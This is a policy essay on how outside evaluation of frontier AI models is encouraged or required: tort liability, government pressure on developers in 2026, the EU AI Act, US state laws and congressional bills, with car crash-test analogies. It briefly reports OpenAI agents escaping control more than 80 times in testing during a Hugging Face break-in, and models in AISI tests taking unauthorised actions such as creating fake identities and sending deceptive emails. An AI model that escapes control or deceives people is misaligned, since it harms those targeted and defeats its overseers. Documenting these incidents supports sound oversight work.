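where B is the burden of the test, d is how much it would reduce the probability of an accident, and H is the harm the accident would do. If the test costs $400 million and the accident would do $50 billion of harm, refusing is unreasonable if the test would cut the probability by more than 0.8 percentage points. If better scheduling reduced the cost to $50 million, a cut of 0.1 points would be enough. A secure and inexpensive evaluation is therefore harder to refuse in court as well as in business.

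The formula includes harm to strangers, but nobody can estimate d, the reduction in accident risk from a test, with much confidence. A test reduces risk only if it finds a flaw that would otherwise have caused harm and the developer acts on it. If the test has a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the developer has a 50 per cent chance of acting on it, and the flaw would otherwise have a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, d is only 0.5 percentage points.

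Refusing a test would look worse if competitors routinely accepted it, because courts often treat departure from an industry's normal practice as evidence of negligence. A developer could be held liable even if its competitors refused too, because following normal practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the owner's two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them.

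The injured person would still have to show that the test would probably have prevented the harm. This would be difficult for the Hugging Face break-in because, as Apollo Research pointed out, testing the final model before release could not have caught it. The developer might also have run good tests itself, or had a sound security reason to turn down a particular evaluator. A refusal should count most against the developer when a qualified evaluator had offered to work under secure access arrangements, test for the danger that later caused the harm, and allow time to fix any problems it found.

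### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and withheld information from investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

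The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not negligence. The complaint's introduction does not allege that OpenAI refused a third-party evaluation, and OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research investigate after the break-in. The suit is therefore about how OpenAI ran its own tests and what it told people about them, so a victory for California would not establish that refusing an outside test is unlawful.

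The suit could still change how OpenAI deals with outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. If California wins, the court might require outside monitoring as one of those changes. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident.

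Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and others, including a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability might have more influence on a decision to refuse testing than a fine the company could easily pay.

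Suits like California's could also discourage testing, because a developer that tests little and promises nothing leaves less evidence for prosecutors to use against it. Treating the refusal of a reasonable, widely accepted test as evidence of negligence would help correct this, because developers could no longer reduce their legal risk by avoiding such tests.

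## Voluntary agreements under government pressure

Lawsuits can take years, and purchasing rules put only part of a developer's revenue at stake. A government that holds some other power over a developer, such as control of the developer's exports, can move faster by asking the company to accept testing, as the US government did in 2026.

### Promises, pressure and legal duties

A voluntary agreement under government pressure falls between a purely voluntary promise and a legal duty. A company can refuse to make a purely voluntary promise, or later break it, without any penalty from the government. A legal duty sets out who must do what and by when, and a court can penalise a company that fails. When an agreement is made under pressure, the developer may lawfully refuse, but it has reason to think that the government would respond by imposing export controls, withholding contracts or seeking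 a new law. Officials don't have to state a threat, or even intend one, if the developer believes there is one.

In the earlier inequality, a self-interested developer submits to a test when G + R > C + pL. Pressure raises R, the cost of refusing. How much depends on the harm K that the government's action would do to the company, and on how much likelier that action becomes if the company refuses. If the probability of action is *t*ᵣ after refusing and *t*ₐ after agreeing, then

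R = (*t*ᵣ − *t*ₐ)K

The invented developer in the earlier example gained 5 from a test that it expected to cost 8, so R has to exceed 3. Suppose the government's action would cost it 100. If refusing raises the chance of action from 2 to 10 per cent, R is 8 and the developer submits. If the chance is still 10 per cent for companies that refuse but 8 per cent for those that cooperate, R is 2 and the developer refuses. A threat therefore works best when companies that cooperate are safe from it.

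### The CAISI agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, under President Biden, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The companies gave up almost nothing by signing. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart, according to a news article reposted on longform.social.

The institute kept testing models after President Trump took office, though observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recounted. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST announced that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements also cover tests after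 release, and experts from other agencies may take part. NIST describes any product improvements that follow as voluntary, so a bad result does not oblige a company to change its model.

The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering advance clearance of new models. The three companies may have signed partly to avoid stricter oversight. But pressure is at most part of the explanation, because they must have started negotiating before those reports, and Microsoft said that such agreements were essential to building trust in advanced AI.

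### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their strongest models early. A draft had asked for 90 days of access. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites Politico's account that Trump meant to sign the draft on 21 May but abruptly rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The signed version asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer.

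The invitation applies only to "covered frontier models". The order told the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon could therefore fall outside the order.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors. These centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Adding an assessor would take time, but the government would still make the final decision, which makes the proposal easier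 for security officials to accept.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

### Anthropic withdraws two models

Ten days later, the government limited access to two AI models without needing a licensing law. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class as its restricted Mythos models, on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic found this so impractical that it switched off both models worldwide.

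RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the directive to national-security concerns and to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after what The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* described as weeks of negotiations.

Anthropic had worked with the government's evaluators since 2024, and the order did not punish it for refusing a test. Other developers could conclude that the government could force a product off the market three days after launch, which made its displeasure look very damaging. They could also conclude that cooperation had not protected Anthropic. In the formula, the episode raised both K and *t*ₐ, so its net effect on the cost of refusing is uncertain. A developer might still have concluded that it was better to argue with officials about jailbreaks before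 a launch than after one.

OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without an order, after the White House asked it to offer the model only to a small number of government-approved partners. A source quoted by CNN's Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it, but its executives said they could not share how the White House made its decisions.

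Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The action against Anthropic probably made the request harder to refuse, although OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. In July a White House official said that participation was "voluntary" and that the government did not approve releases. This was hard to reconcile with the fact that both companies by then needed the government's approval for their lists of early users.

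### Meta as the last American holdout

On 23 June, the New York Times, citing four people, reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review (Reuters, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, 2026). Herald Business reported that the pressure came through confidential emails. By then, Meta was the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement.

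Meta's models had recently become harder to test without the company's consent. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April.

No official is known to have threatened Meta. A Commerce Department spokesman, Ben Kass, confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements, according to Quartz (2026). But the Times's report appeared while Anthropic's two models were still offline, so Meta already knew what the government could do. Meta's best commercial reason to refuse was also weaker because its main American competitors had accepted the same kind of test in the five existing agreements.

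Meta never publicly objected. Its spokesman, Francis Brennan, said the company was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. Stanciuc suggests that a company investing so heavily in AI would want to keep its newest designs secret, and notes that a breach had already put some of Meta's training secrets at risk. This motive is plausible but unconfirmed. Meta had let Apollo Research, Irregular and others examine Muse Spark, so it evidently did not object to all outside testing. If it objected to anything, it was more likely the government's terms or the government itself.

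On 4 August, six weeks after the Times's report, Meta attended a White House meeting on a new framework for reviewing frontier models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Meta accepted government review in principle, but neither Meta nor CAISI is known to have announced an agreement between them.

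It is unclear how much the pressure achieved. Meta had said in June that it expected to sign, and the framework it accepted in August did not yet exist when officials sent their emails. Pressure may have sped up a decision Meta would have made anyway. It is also unknown whether the government has tested any Meta model since, including Muse Wonder, released in October. If it has not, Meta's acceptance has added nothing to coverage.

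### The secret framework

The administration issued the August framework about nine weeks after the June order, which is very fast for rules this important. But it decided to show the details only to a select group of companies that might take part, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

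The known details come from people who spoke to reporters. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a "national-security risk", but that it doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials would run the review instead of a single agency. Reviewers would keep the submitted models in high-security environments and log access to them, and the developer's own employees would have limited access during the review. Limiting employees' access could be valuable because it might restrict a company's internal use of an untested model, but it could also be a serious burden, depending on how strictly officials apply it.

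Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This rules out reviewing early checkpoints, the easiest way to avoid delay, so a 30-day review would take up 43 per cent of a ten-week release cycle. The developer could work on its next model during the review, but customers would still have to wait for the current one.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Most of the strongest Chinese models, which worry U.S. officials most, are open-weight. CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, but usually only after release.

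Officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies, and some smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Developers that publish their weights are unsure whether they could submit a model at all. Staying outside the framework could also help a company, because it avoids a month's delay and may find it easier to catch up. Without the framework's text, small developers cannot tell which of these effects to plan for.

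The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to run the oversight, where people could question it. Their shared objection to the secrecy is more persuasive because these critics disagree about how much regulation there should be.

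The order may also reduce what the public learns from CAISI. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and that CAISI's ability to share its findings was in question. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the doubt mainly concerns American models, which companies hand over in confidence.

### The September accord

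On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House accord. Its main author was Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, where he sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the companies met Trump for lunch, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

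In 14 weeks, Meta thus went from being the last American holdout to drafting the industry's terms. The terms suited a company that might have had reservations about government testing. Each signatory would set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they worked, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. None of this would require a company to let anyone measure what its models can do. A company that helps write a voluntary agreement is likely to leave out what it most dislikes. However, there is no evidence that Zuckerberg wrote the accord to avoid such tests, and five other companies found it acceptable.

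Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, for unknown reasons. Microsoft already had an agreement with CAISI that provided for pre-release tests, so its absence from the accord is weak evidence that it is unwilling to accept evaluation. Amazon has no publicly known agreement of either kind and is a more plausible holdout.

Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over it. The accord contains no penalties, though it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, which is very mild pressure. Some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California,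 questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Zuckerberg answered that the accord was only a start that the whole industry could agree on.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on dates. Semafor described the accord as "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The first two columns of the table give the deadlines listed in Stan's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The other two cover how far outsiders could tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

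| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads the team, if the company says | Whether the team can delay a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | What the auditor may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap | Whether the controls work |
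| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board committee of independent members to meet and check compliance | Whether the committee met | What the directors saw and decided |

The dates are an improvement because a company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will clearly have missed a deadline. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the commitments include no penalties and don't explicitly require capability testing. The deadlines also come in an odd order, since a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and its board committee could meet before the auditor has reported anything. The last commitment is also weaker because it only requires a company to aim to hold a meeting, so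 a company that fails to hold one has arguably kept its word.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

Earlier promises to the White House have a mixed record. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made commitments to the Biden administration that included internal and external testing before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on their public disclosures about eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

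A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or just that it said nothing. Secrecy is easier to excuse when it concerns how a company protects its model weights, because details could help a thief. But neither the public nor competitors deciding whether to keep the same promise can give a company credit for something they cannot check.

Developers were also slow to provide the early access to models that they had promised. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything close to early access. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements with the US institute, and by the end of 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from each company before its release. Having a named evaluator and a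 written agreement seems to have helped, even without much of a threat behind them.

Car makers have shown that a voluntary promise can work. In 2016, 20 of them promised US regulators and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they would fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new passenger vehicles by September 2022, and by late 2023 all 20 had met the target. They reported their progress every year, and anyone could check whether a car in a showroom had the system. The December commitments would be more credible if the companies also reported every year, giving the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the date of the report.

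### American and British evaluators

Pressure from one government can interfere with another's testing. The United States has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let its agencies test new models before the UK's AISI does. That would be a retreat from 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute planned to work closely with its UK counterpart on both companies' models.

The American government might understandably want to test a new model first. If the model can find flaws in American computer systems, officials would like to repair them before more people gain access, including people in allied governments. But testing one after the other can prevent the second test from being done properly. Suppose the American review takes 30 days and AISI then needs 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. A developer would wait 58 days for both, compared with 30 if they ran at the same time. AISI has no legal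 power to make the company wait, so a developer in a hurry would probably shorten the British test or postpone it until after release.

Losing that test would matter partly because AISI publishes some of what it finds, whereas the American framework is secret. AISI still had good access in July 2026, when Nolan reports that it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The public learned of this because AISI disclosed it, but the episode also gives developers a reason to ask how securely AISI runs its tests.

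The two governments could avoid the conflict by testing at the same time and sharing their results. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so they can still cooperate when neither needs the developer's permission.

### Whether the pressure is worth its costs

The best argument for pressure is speed. CAISI went from two agreements to five in May, and Meta had accepted the framework by August. By comparison, the annual audits that Illinois requires don't start until January 2028. Officials can also revise a voluntary agreement in weeks when a new danger appears, whereas a legislature might take years to amend a law.

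American pressure reaches many developers, but mainly those in the United States. Five of the leading American developers have agreements with CAISI, and a sixth has accepted a review framework. No comparable agreement with Mistral or the Chinese developers is publicly known. A company that sells mostly outside the United States or gives its model weights away would have less to fear from losing access to American customers.

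Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a published list of weaknesses could help attackers. These risks justify hiding the test questions but not the rules about which companies are covered, who reviews their models and how long the review takes. The government could publish those rules, and a list of the models that developers had submitted or declined to submit, without revealing the tests.

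Arbitrary decisions are a more serious problem because they weaken the pressure to cooperate. If officials may restrict a model whether or not its developer cooperates, the developer gains little by cooperating. The government could strengthen the incentive by promising not to restrict a model that had completed the review unless new evidence of danger emerged. It would also need to state its reasons for any restriction. OpenAI could not explain to its customers why some of them had been approved for GPT-5.6, which makes it hard for another developer to know how to earn approval.

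The arrangements also depend heavily on one divided administration. According to reports described by LaCasse, Sacks favoured innovation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, and a third group backed the voluntary early access that became the order. The access period shrank by two-thirds between the draft and the final version. A developer that dislikes the current terms may reasonably hope that further disagreement in the White House will produce better ones, and a future president could revoke the order.

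The two 2024 agreements survived a change of president and party, which suggests that voluntary testing can outlast the officials who arranged it. But the new administration renegotiated both, and developers have no assurance that the current terms will last beyond January 2029, when Trump's presidency ends.

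## Legal requirements to be evaluated

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but repealing a law takes another vote of the legislature. A law can also address a developer's fear that competitors will skip the test, if it requires every developer to take it. But AI safety laws differ greatly in what they require, and some don't require any outside test.

### Three kinds of rule

Type approval, the strictest kind of rule, forbids a maker to sell a product model until the model has passed set tests. A European car maker submits a sample car, an approved laboratory tests it, and a national authority certifies the design. The maker can then sell identical cars throughout the EU, and the authority periodically checks that the factory still builds cars to the approved design.

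A looser rule makes sellers test the product and publish the result. EU tyre labels have shown a grade for grip on wet roads since 2012, so people who buy cheap tyres can see if the grade is mediocre. The loosest rule lets sellers skip the test if they say so publicly, much as American window stickers mark some cars "Not Rated".

Type approval depends on an agreed pass mark. Engineers can state how much force a crash-test dummy's chest may take, but nobody has settled how much a model may help a novice with a pathogen before it becomes too dangerous to sell. A duty to test and publish needs only an agreed test, and a duty to explain why a test was skipped doesn't even need that. But the rules that are easiest to write also put the least pressure on reluctant developers. A company that refuses type approval loses all its profit in that market, while one that admits it skipped a test suffers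 only embarrassment, which has rarely cost AI developers much money.

### Crash laws and star ratings in Europe

Until the late 1990s, the main European rule on frontal crashes limited how far the steering column could move back when a car hit a flat wall. In 1996, the EU adopted two directives, on frontal and side impacts, that required carmakers to measure likely injuries with dummies. Euro NCAP published its first ratings a few months later.

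| | 1996 directives | Euro NCAP in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal crash | 56 km/h, 40 per cent of the car's front | 64 km/h, 40 per cent of the car's front |
| Side crash | Trolley at 50 km/h | Trolley at 50 km/h |
| Result | Pass or fail | Stars, published |
| Start | New designs from October 1998, all new cars from October 2003 | First results in February 1997 |

Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so Euro NCAP's frontal test had (64/56)² = 1.31 times as much energy as the legal one. A car could pass the legal test comfortably and still do badly in the ratings.

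Euro NCAP based its ratings on crash tests that a committee of European government researchers had developed for the directives, but it ran the frontal test at a higher speed. Car makers could complain that the speed was too high, but they could hardly call the method arbitrary when their own governments were about to require it.

Ratings influenced later laws. Euro NCAP tested pedestrian protection from the start, and EU law began to require pedestrian tests for new designs in 2005. In 2009, Euro NCAP began rewarding electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The EU made it compulsory on new designs in 2011. By then many carmakers fitted it, which made it harder to argue that the rule was impractical.

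The directives took seven years to cover every new car, and the Rover 100 had left the market before they applied to any manufacturer. But they also bound companies that didn't care about star ratings. Dacia can decide that its customers won't pay for a better rating, but its cars must still pass the legal test to be sold.

### India's zero-star cars

India had crash-test ratings before it had comparable laws. In January 2014, Global NCAP published tests of five popular small cars, including the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800 and the Tata Nano. All five got zero stars for protecting adults. Volkswagen withdrew the version of its Polo without airbags, and the version with airbags got four stars.

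The Datsun Go, a new budget car from Nissan, got zero stars that November. Global NCAP found the body so weak that adding airbags would not have helped much. Its chairman, Max Mosley, wrote to Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, urging him to withdraw the car. Nissan replied that the Go met Indian regulations, and it kept selling the car. This was true because India did not yet require the frontal and side crash tests that Europe did.

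India introduced such tests for new models in October 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The frontal test used the speed set by European law, 56 km/h. The zero-star results probably helped prompt these requirements, although India had also been moving towards international standards for other reasons. In December 2018, Tata's Nexon became the first Indian-made car to get five stars from Global NCAP.

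In October 2023, the Indian government started a crash-test rating programme, Bharat NCAP, with a frontal test at 64 km/h. Carmakers choose whether to enter their cars. Tata volunteered two large cars, and both got five stars in the first results. A voluntary rating is less worrying when there is a legal minimum, because a carmaker that declines the rating must still meet that minimum. AI developers that decline a voluntary evaluation usually have no legal minimum to meet.

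### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal minimum for frontier models. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation that seem just as capable. The duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, even if the developer is based elsewhere or publishes the model's weights.

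Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. The duty to have outsiders test the models comes from a code of practice published in July 2025, not from Article 55. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe the code as a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act.

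Under the code, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. The developer chooses the evaluators and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. It may not store or analyse their test data without permission. With that data, it could train its next model to answer the test questions safely.

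The code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which is close to AL3, the highest access level. In late 2025, the most access that OpenAI, xAI or Z.ai reported giving anyone was to a helpful-only model with its filters off. A developer could argue that these are only examples, and Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't define "appropriate" access. But an evaluator who asks for gradients can at least cite a document that the developer has signed.

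An early draft of the code was stricter. According to The Decoder, it required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The final code has two exceptions.

The first exemption lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's standard. This spares evaluators from retesting every minor variant, but the result depends heavily on which benchmarks the developer uses for the comparison. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on Cybench but not on the harder CyScenarioBench, so a developer using only the easier test could get an exemption for a much more dangerous model.

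The second exception applies when a developer has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which is a mild form of presuming the worst about unmeasured risks. But the developer makes that decision itself, so the presumption has little effect unless the AI Office checks the decision.

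### Who signed and what Meta owes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

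Kaplan was right that the code asks for more outside testing than the Act does. Under the Act, Meta can do all the testing itself, though it still has to evaluate its models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It also has to convince the AI Office that its way of doing this is good enough.

The AI Office gained new powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these include obtaining access to a model to evaluate it, ordering a developer to reduce a risk, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare adds that the office can commission independent experts, whose access can extend to source code. These powers apply to both OpenAI, which signed the EU's code of practice, and Meta, which did not. By not signing, Meta avoided a routine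 duty to hire evaluators, but it can't lawfully refuse evaluators sent by the AI Office.

The AI Office may evaluate a model only when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. So far the European Commission has stressed cooperation. In its answers to common questions, it says that the AI Office has held technical "compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025 and that most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice.

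According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models released before 2 August 2025 need not comply until August 2027. This delay matters less for models that their developers replace every few months. The EU has also postponed its separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* makes clear that this does not affect the duties of frontier developers.

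### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Gounardes and Bores (2025), who sponsored a similar New York bill, welcomed SB 53 in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* as proof that safeguards were "both necessary and possible". The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

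These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A company can comply by writing that none did, and it doesn't have to give a reason. SB 53 is therefore a rule of the third kind, although it does require a developer that used no third-party evaluators to disclose that. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

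New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office to oversee frontier developers, which could check evaluations if legislators later want that.

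The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and Charnock and colleagues count it among the existing legal requirements for third-party scrutiny. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their precautions. The bill's yearly audits, which start in January 2028, check compliance rather than what a model can do. But if a developer's framework promised an outside evaluation of every new model, the auditor would have to notice any missing evaluation.

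| Law | Outside testing it requires | Who chooses the outsider | How a developer can avoid an outside capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None routinely; the AI Office can order an evaluation | AI Office | Test the model itself and satisfy the office |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation of systemic risks | Developer | Decline to sign, or use one of the two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | None; disclosure of any third-party role | Developer | State that no third party took part |
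| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None; duties close to California's | Developer | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | Developer | Promise no such test in its framework |

None of the five laws and codes makes every frontier developer pass an outsider's test before release.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would go further. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale.

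In July 2026, the Democratic senator Mark Warner proposed giving the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. The bill would not let the government block a release or make a developer fix anything, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the developer would have to hand over the model's weights and details of how it runs. This is a lot to ask of companies that worry about theft, especially since a tester could do the same work on the developer's own servers.

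Warner's next bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. On 29 September, the day the White House accord was signed, he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he complained the bill gave the board too much authority and ignored the "patchwork" of state laws, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges".

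Cruz had been negotiating his own bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Under one version, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps (Reuters (2026), *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The main dispute was over who would run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. By late September, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

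Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published principles in October that included federal testing. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove in time, since the evidence would often come from tests the developer had arranged. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would revise that wording after safety advocates criticised it.

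Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would require the largest developers to submit to verification by government-licensed private organisations. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls this an "independent crash test" rather than an audit. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to stop its release.

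By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal backing, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a release, which is type approval for AI. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

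| Proposal | Who would test | When | Could the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Before release | Yes, if the developer did not take part |
| Warner's July bill | National Security Agency | At least 21 days before release | No |
| Warner's September bill | AI Safety Board | At least 45 days before release | Unclear; the board could enforce standards |
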